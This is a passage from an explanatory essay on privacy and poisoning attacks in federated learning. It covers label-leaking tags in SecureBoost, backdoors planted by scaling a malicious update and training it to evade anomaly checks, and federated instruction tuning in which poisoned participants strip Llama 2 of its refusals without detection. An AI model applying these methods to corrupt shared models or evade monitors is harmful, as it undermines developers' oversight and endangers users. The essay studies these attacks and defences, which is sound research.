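Weng and colleagues showed that the bank can learn much more from the totals. The encryption works on 1,024-bit numbers, but a gradient takes up only 64 bits, and the software normally fills the rest with zeros. The bank can hide a tag for each customer there. Suppose four customers get the tags 1, 10, 100 and 1000. When the shop adds up the encrypted values in a bin, it also adds up the tags. If the bank decrypts a total and finds that the tags add up to 101, the first and third customers are in that bin. The actual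 tags combine a group number with random digits to fit in more customers.

In a test on the Credit dataset, the attacker tagged 1,860 of the 30,000 customers while training a single tree and placed every one in the correct bin for all ten of the victim's features. The "100% accuracy" in recovering the ordering therefore applies to about 6% of the customers. Schemes that tagged more customers had lower success rates, in some cases below 10%. The ordering does not reveal actual amounts, but decision trees need only the order. A model trained on the leaked ordering was 81.23% accurate, the same as the original.

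Weng and colleagues called this attacker semi-honest because it completes every step of the protocol. But it deliberately alters what it encrypts, which is closer to malicious behaviour. The shop cannot check for tags because it cannot decrypt the numbers. Weng and colleagues considered hiding which customers are in each bin, but doubted that this would stop an attacker who puts the tags inside the gradients. They also rejected differential privacy, arguing that it protects individuals but not the ordering as a whole.

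The finished trees also leak information. In Li and colleagues' attack, the bank requests predictions for invented customers aged 0, 10, 20 and so on, sees where the result jumps, and keeps dividing that interval until it finds the shop's cut-off. It then knows the range in which each real customer's value lies. This took a little over five hours for a model in which 102 branching points belonged to the victim. As with regression, the bank must be able to choose the shop's inputs. *Feature Inference Attack on Model Predictions in Vertical Federated Learning* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2020) also uses predictions to infer the other party's features. Encrypting the training does not prevent such attacks, because the information comes from the model's predictions.

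FATE also had a software bug, CVE-2020-25459, that let attackers read sensitive information while companies trained decision trees together. INCIBE's *CVE-2020-25459* (2022) lists versions 0.1 to 1.4.2 as affected and gives the bug a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. OpenCVE's *CVE-2020-25459* (2022) links to a change in FATE's code that fixed it. The bug is a criticism of old versions of the program, whereas Weng and colleagues' attacks work on a correct implementation of the protocols.

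### Repairs and their price

*Vertical Federated Learning* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2022), a survey Yang co-wrote, lists both of Weng and colleagues' attacks and notes that the one on regression requires a corrupted coordinator.

In FATE's version 2.0 documentation, *Federated Logistic Regression* rates the method that uses a coordinator as less secure than an alternative called SSHE-LR, and recommends SSHE-LR where possible. *Federated Linear Regression* has a similar warning. SSHE-LR combines homomorphic encryption with secret sharing, which splits a number into random-looking pieces, such as 7 into 52 and −45, and gives each company one piece. It has no coordinator for the bank to collude with, so Weng and colleagues' regression attack no longer works as designed. The documentation does not state whether the change was a response to the attacks. The coordinated method remains available,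 and in version 1.11 it could shuffle its batches every round. Shuffling hinders attacks that follow one batch over several rounds, but a bank with the coordinator's key could still follow a single customer's score.

The first repair to SecureBoost came in the original paper, where Cheng and colleagues proposed that the bank train the first tree alone, because that tree's leaves reveal the most about the labels. The change hardly affected prediction quality, and they judged the remaining leakage low enough "to ensure a safe protocol".

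Later work by Yang and others undercuts that judgement. In *Hyperparameter Optimization for SecureBoost via Constrained Multi-Objective Federated Learning*, Kang, Ren and colleagues (2024) attacked SecureBoost from the shop's side. Their attacker follows the protocol and counts how often two customers land in the same leaf. Two customers who share a leaf in 15 of 20 trees have a similarity of 0.75. The attacker groups similar customers, knows one label in each group, and assigns that label to the rest of the group. On artificial data with two classes, the attack got up to 84% of the labels right, compared with 50% for guessing.

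When the bank trained ten trees alone, leakage fell by 25.1% and the model's performance by 1.6%. If leakage started at 84%, the attacker would still have been right about 59% of the time if the 25.1% means percentage points, or 63% if it means a share of the original. In another defence, the bank stops sharing a branch once most of the customers in it have the same label, and finishes that branch alone. Kang and colleagues also tested default settings based on FATE and a related system, in which the bank trains one tree alone, as Cheng and colleagues had proposed. These settings protected labels worst of all those compared. FATE 1.11.2 includes the defence in which the bank trains some trees alone.

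Since more protection usually reduces accuracy, consistent with the no-free-lunch theorems, Kang and colleagues built a search for good compromises. It tries different numbers of shared and private trees, tree depths and thresholds for closing a branch. It measures each combination by its prediction error, encryption time and the success rate of the label attack. The search combines and varies the best candidates over 40 generations, keeping those that no other candidate beats on all three measures. Companies can set limits, such as a maximum leakage of 0.6, and choose from the candidates that meet them. On data about 30,000 credit card customers, the search scored 0.920 on a combined measure of the three goals, against 0.746 for a systematic grid search and 0.094 for the default settings. The comparison somewhat favors the search, since the measure rewards a wide range of options and there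 were only three sets of defaults.

Settings chosen this way may not protect against attacks other than the one used to test them. *A Survey of Privacy Threats and Defense in Vertical Federated Learning* (2024) describes another attack, ID2Graph, that also exploits the lists of customers at each branching point. *LEA* (2026) presents a further label attack on vertical federated learning. The Pivot system avoids revealing intermediate results by adding secure multi-party computation to the encryption, but Kang and colleagues considered that kind of protection too demanding for many practical uses.

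## Corrupted models, and what privacy leaves out of safety

A participant in federated learning can poison the shared model without seeing anyone else's data. It only has to send a bad update, because the coordinator normally averages in every update it receives. Some attackers want the model to fail in general, while others plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only on inputs the attacker has chosen, so the model passes ordinary tests.

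In his 2020 lecture, Yang gave the example of a model that classifies a stop sign as a speed limit sign when the stop sign has a small yellow mark on it. The remedy he presented searches for the smallest change that makes the model assign every image to a given class. If a tiny change is enough, it is probably the trigger, and the defender removes the parts of the network that respond to it. This works when the trigger is a visible mark, but backdoors can also work without one.

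### Replacing the shared model

In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018), Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues made an image model classify cars with racing stripes as birds and a text model complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". These backdoors work on unaltered photographs and sentences. Yang listed the paper among the challenges for federated learning in his December 2022 slides.

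An attacker who trains on doctored data and sends the result achieves little, because averaging dilutes it. Suppose ten participants share a model with a single weight, now 3.5, and training is nearly finished, so the nine honest ones send back about 3.5. The attacker wants 3.7. If it sends 3.7, the average is only 3.52. So it multiplies its change of 0.2 by ten and sends 5.5:

$$\frac{9 \times 3.5 + 5.5}{10} = 3.7$$

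In general, if $G$ is the current model and $X$ the one the attacker wants, it sends

$$G + \frac{n}{\eta}(X - G),$$

where $n$ is the number of participants and η sets how strongly each round's updates move the model. Bagdasaryan and colleagues called this model replacement.

They tested it on CIFAR-10 photographs with 100 participants, and on posts by 83,293 Reddit users, each counted as a participant. One attacker taking part in one round raised the backdoor's success rate to almost 100% without affecting the model's ordinary accuracy. The backdoor faded as honest participants continued training, but even a poorly chosen one worked for more than 20 further rounds. Planting ten backdoors at once reduced ordinary accuracy by less than 1%.

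An attacker who controlled several participants could renew the backdoor. On the Reddit task, controlling 8 of about 80,000 participants was enough for an average success rate of 50%. An attacker who could only poison the training data needed far more participants. The paper gives inconsistent figures for how many, with 400 in the introduction but 2.5% in the results, which would be about 2,000.

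### Privacy gets in the way of inspection

When a server receives each participant's value separately, one 5.5 among nine 3.5s is good reason to suspect tampering. Under secure aggregation, the server receives only the total, 37, which ten honest participants could also have produced by sending 3.7 each. The total doesn't show whether anyone tampered with the model, or who did. Bagdasaryan and colleagues noted that checks for unusual updates could in theory be built into secure aggregation, but called doing this securely and efficiently a difficult open problem.

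Removing secure aggregation would expose participants to gradient inversion, and the attacker could still hide. Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained the malicious model to minimise

$$\alpha L_{class} + (1-\alpha) L_{ano},$$

where $L_{class}$ measures errors on the ordinary task and the backdoor, $L_{ano}$ measures how unusual the model looks to the server, and α sets the balance. Honest updates also differ a lot, because people's data differ, and this gives the attacker cover.

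One defence, Krum, replaces the average with the single update closest to its neighbours. This helped the attacker, who only had to submit a model close to the current one. Another defence, taking the median of the updates, limits any one participant's influence, but it reduced the Reddit model's accuracy from 19.3% to 16.2% even when nobody attacked.

Differential privacy helps somewhat because it limits each participant's influence, but the attack still worked when 5% of the participants in a round were malicious. Settings strict enough to stop it also made the model much less accurate. *Challenges of Trustworthy Federated Learning* (Rodríguez-Barroso, García-Márquez and colleagues, 2025) still listed protection against both poisoning and privacy attacks as unfinished work.

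### Yang's reply: FedCut

The 2022 slides introduce a defence called FedSpectral right after the page on backdoors. *FedCut* (Gu, Fan and colleagues, 2022), which Yang co-wrote, describes the defence in full under its new name. It targets colluders, participants who coordinate their bad updates to evade defences that look for isolated outliers.

FedCut begins by measuring how similar every pair of updates is:

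$$A_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\|g_i - g_j\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $g_i$ and $g_j$ are two participants' updates, and σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Suppose five participants send 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 5.0 and 5.1, and σ is 1. The similarity between 1.0 and 1.1 is 0.995, while that between 1.0 and 5.0 is about 0.0003. A graph with the participants as points and the similarities as the strengths of the links between them has two tight clusters.

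The method then cuts the graph into $c$ groups, $B_1$ to $B_c$, so as to minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{c} \frac{W(B_i, \overline{B_i})}{Vol(B_i)}.$$

$W$ measures the links between a group and everyone outside it, and $Vol$ is the total strength of its members' links. Dividing by $Vol$ makes the method less likely to cut off one weakly connected participant. Gu and colleagues add up this quantity over the rounds so far, so colluders who keep acting together become easier to spot.

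The number of colluding groups is not known in advance, so FedCut estimates it from the eigenvalues of the similarity table, numbers that summarise the table's structure. After rescaling, each separate cluster has about one eigenvalue close to 1. In the example, two eigenvalues are close to 1 and three are close to 0, so there are two groups.

With 100 participants, 30 of them attackers, the estimated number of groups depends on the attack. If the attackers send random noise, the estimate is 31, with the honest participants in one group and each attacker alone. If all the attackers send the same bad update, the estimate is two. If they all copy one honest participant, it is 70, because the copies are so alike that the other honest participants look unrelated by comparison. An estimate above 50 therefore indicates copying, and the method isolates the cluster of copies, together with the honest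 participant they copied. It then treats the largest remaining group as honest and averages only that group's updates.

Gu and colleagues compared FedCut with eight other defences against nine attacks, with 30 attackers among 100 participants. The averages below also include a run without an attack.

| | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging, no attack | 92.5% | 90.1% | 69.4% |
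| FedCut, average | 92.2% | 89.4% | 66.7% |
| Best other defence, average | 90.1% | 85.5% | 56.7% |
| FedCut, worst attack | 91.9% | 87.5% | 63.1% |
| Best other defence, worst attack | 74.3% | 75.8% | 12.4% |

These results are strong, especially against the worst attacks, but all nine attacks try to make the model less accurate, and none plants a backdoor. Gu and colleagues reasoned that a lone attacker whose update falls within the normal range can count as honest. That makes sense if the attacker wants to ruin the model, since an ordinary-looking update does little damage. A backdoor attacker, however, trains its update to look ordinary.

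FedCut also needs an honest majority. With two banks, it cannot identify which of two dissimilar updates is the bad one. It does not work under secure aggregation, because the server has to compare individual updates. Gu and colleagues acknowledged the privacy risk and left combining FedCut with homomorphic encryption or differential privacy to future work.

### How many participants can an attacker control?

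In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argued that research on poisoning routinely assumes far more attackers than a real system would face. Two of the four authors worked at Google, whose Gboard keyboard has about a billion installations. An attacker would have to control 250 million phones to reach 25% of them. Shejwalkar and colleagues considered 0.1% a realistic maximum for attackers who poison data, and 0.01% for those who break into devices and manipulate the updates directly.

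At those rates they attacked systems that used plain averaging and no defence:

| Dataset | No attack | Poisoned data (0.1%) | Manipulated updates (0.01%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Shejwalkar and colleagues called this highly robust. That description fits the results in the middle column better than those in the last, since they also wrote that a fall in accuracy from 85% to between 78% and 82% would be significant for a live service. Their claim is stronger when the server uses a defence. With 1% of participants malicious, robust methods kept the loss of accuracy below 1% in most settings.

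Limiting the size of each update worked about as well as more elaborate methods. In the ten-participant example, a limit of 0.1 reduces the attacker's 5.5 to 3.6, and the average moves only to 3.51. But the server has to measure each update to enforce the limit, so secure aggregation is an obstacle here too unless participants can prove the size of their updates without revealing them.

For partnerships between companies, the setting Yang cared most about, Shejwalkar and colleagues found that poisoned data had no effect even against plain averaging. They named WeBank's credit-risk models as a real-world example of federated learning. They also thought companies were unlikely to send manipulated updates, because contracts bind them and professionals maintain their software. This is a reasonable argument about incentives, but it does not cover a partner that has been hacked or decides cheating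 is worth the risk.

Shejwalkar and colleagues studied only attacks that reduce accuracy, not backdoors. The backdoor attack used 8 attackers among 80,000 Reddit users, or 0.01% of participants, which is the rate Shejwalkar and colleagues considered realistic for manipulated updates. So their limit does not rule out that attack.

Recent work has not settled the question. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) describes model replacement as highly effective but less realistic, and notes that a single attacker's backdoor may fade over later rounds. *FedSurrogate* (2026) proposes a defence that replaces the most suspicious layers of a flagged participant's model with layers from a similar, trusted participant. Like FedCut, the defence has to compare individual models.

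### Unsafe examples in a language model

Poisoning can also affect alignment, meaning whether an AI system does what its developers and users intend. Companies often train language models on example requests and responses, partly to teach them to refuse dangerous requests. Several organisations can do this together through federated learning, and FATE has an extension for language models.

Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*, simulated ten participants training Meta's Llama 2 model. Seven used ordinary conversations, and three used examples in which the model complied with harmful requests. The researchers gave the trained model a standard set of harmful requests, and a separate classifier judged whether its replies were safe. In one set of tests, the share of safe replies fell from 66% without an attack to 26% when the harmful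 examples came from a public dataset, and to 11% when they were machine-written. The model's score for general helpfulness hardly changed, so ordinary use would not have revealed the damage.

Six existing defences raised the share of safe replies by about five percentage points at most. These defences screen for unusual updates, but learning to answer a harmful request in detail changes a model in much the same way as learning to answer a harmless one. Ye and colleagues compared the participants' updates and found that the attackers' updates did not form a separate cluster. They did not test FedCut, but it depends on such clusters and would probably perform poorly too.

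Their own defence repairs the model after the last round, without trying to identify the attackers. The server trains the finished model a little more on 1,000 examples of safe and helpful behaviour. When another language model generated these examples, the share of safe replies rose from 26% to 84%, higher than it was without an attack. When the damaged model generated its own, the share rose to 73%, though helpfulness fell somewhat. The repair also worked with 100 participants, 30 of them malicious.

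This approach avoids the conflict with secure aggregation, because the server needs only the combined model. If only the participants can decrypt that model, one of them has to carry out the repair. Whoever repairs the model decides what counts as safe, and could use the same step to make it less safe. Ye and colleagues tested only Llama 2, which is small and old by current standards.

### What "trustworthy" leaves out

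A federated model could be harmful even if no data leaked and no participant could corrupt it. For example, a lender and an online shop could train an accurate, private and efficient model to find people likely to accept a loan they cannot afford.

That model could meet the core of the definition of trustworthiness that Yang's group uses. In *Optimizing Privacy, Utility, and Efficiency in Constrained Multi-Objective Federated Learning*, for which Yang was corresponding author, Kang, Gu and colleagues (2023) called a federated system trustworthy if it optimises the trade-off among at least privacy, utility and efficiency. Utility means performance on test data, which measures how well the model does its task but not whether the task is a good one. They also called robustness, fairness, protection of ownership rights and explainability crucial. Fairness here means that the model works well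 for every participant, which includes the lender and the shop but not the borrowers, and that each participant is paid for its contribution.

Yang's three laws have a similar gap. The lecture began with Asimov's laws, which forbid a robot to harm people and require it to obey them. Yang replaced these with privacy, security and explainability, none of which specifies what an AI system should aim at, what people may use it for, or who has the authority to stop it. *A Survey of Trustworthy Federated Learning* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), written separately from Yang's work, leaves the same gap by defining trustworthy federated learning in terms of privacy, robustness and security.

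The European Commission's ethics guidelines are broader, with seven requirements that include human oversight, societal well-being and accountability. Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues used them to review federated learning and found that it makes some kinds of oversight harder. Training may involve thousands of devices, each of which might need a person to supervise it. Privacy also prevents anyone from keeping a complete central record of where the training data came from, which makes it harder to trace a bias or an error to its source.

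Vertical federated learning has what Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues called a "double black box". If a bank refuses a loan using a model it trained jointly with a shop, the person responsible for the decision may not understand the shop's part of the score or how the parts combine. Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues knew of no research that addressed this problem. They found more progress in other areas, including ways for people to correct models on individual devices and to trace a model's behaviour back to particular participants.

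The best defence of Yang is that he offered federated learning as one component and asked for others separately. Early in the same 2020 lecture, he said that AI needs people to supervise it and debug its problems. When discussing explainability, he showed a bank's loan model giving reasons such as "Low Liabilities" to developers, regulators and borrowers, whose feedback went back into the system. It would also be unfair to expect a method for private training to settle what banks may do with their models. But he did not explain who may overrule a model when the companies that trained it disagree.

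Privacy and alignment are harder to treat as separate jobs in Yang's recent work, which applies federated learning to foundation models, large general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. *Advances and Open Challenges in Federated Foundation Models* (Ren, Yu and colleagues, 2024), a survey he co-wrote, includes trustworthiness among its topics. *Ten Challenging Problems in Federated Foundation Models* (2025), which he also co-wrote, describes large models and participants' smaller specialised ones learning from each other. Its problems include the use of private data, incentives, efficiency, watermarks in models, and unlearning, which means removing the influence of particular training data. Alignment, misuse and human control are not among the ten, although unlearning could help to undo a malicious participant's influence.

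A credit model learns its goal from labels that record whether customers repaid. A language model learns which requests to refuse partly from examples, and in federated training those examples come from participants whose data nobody else may read. Someone still has to decide which requests the finished model should refuse and test whether it refuses them.
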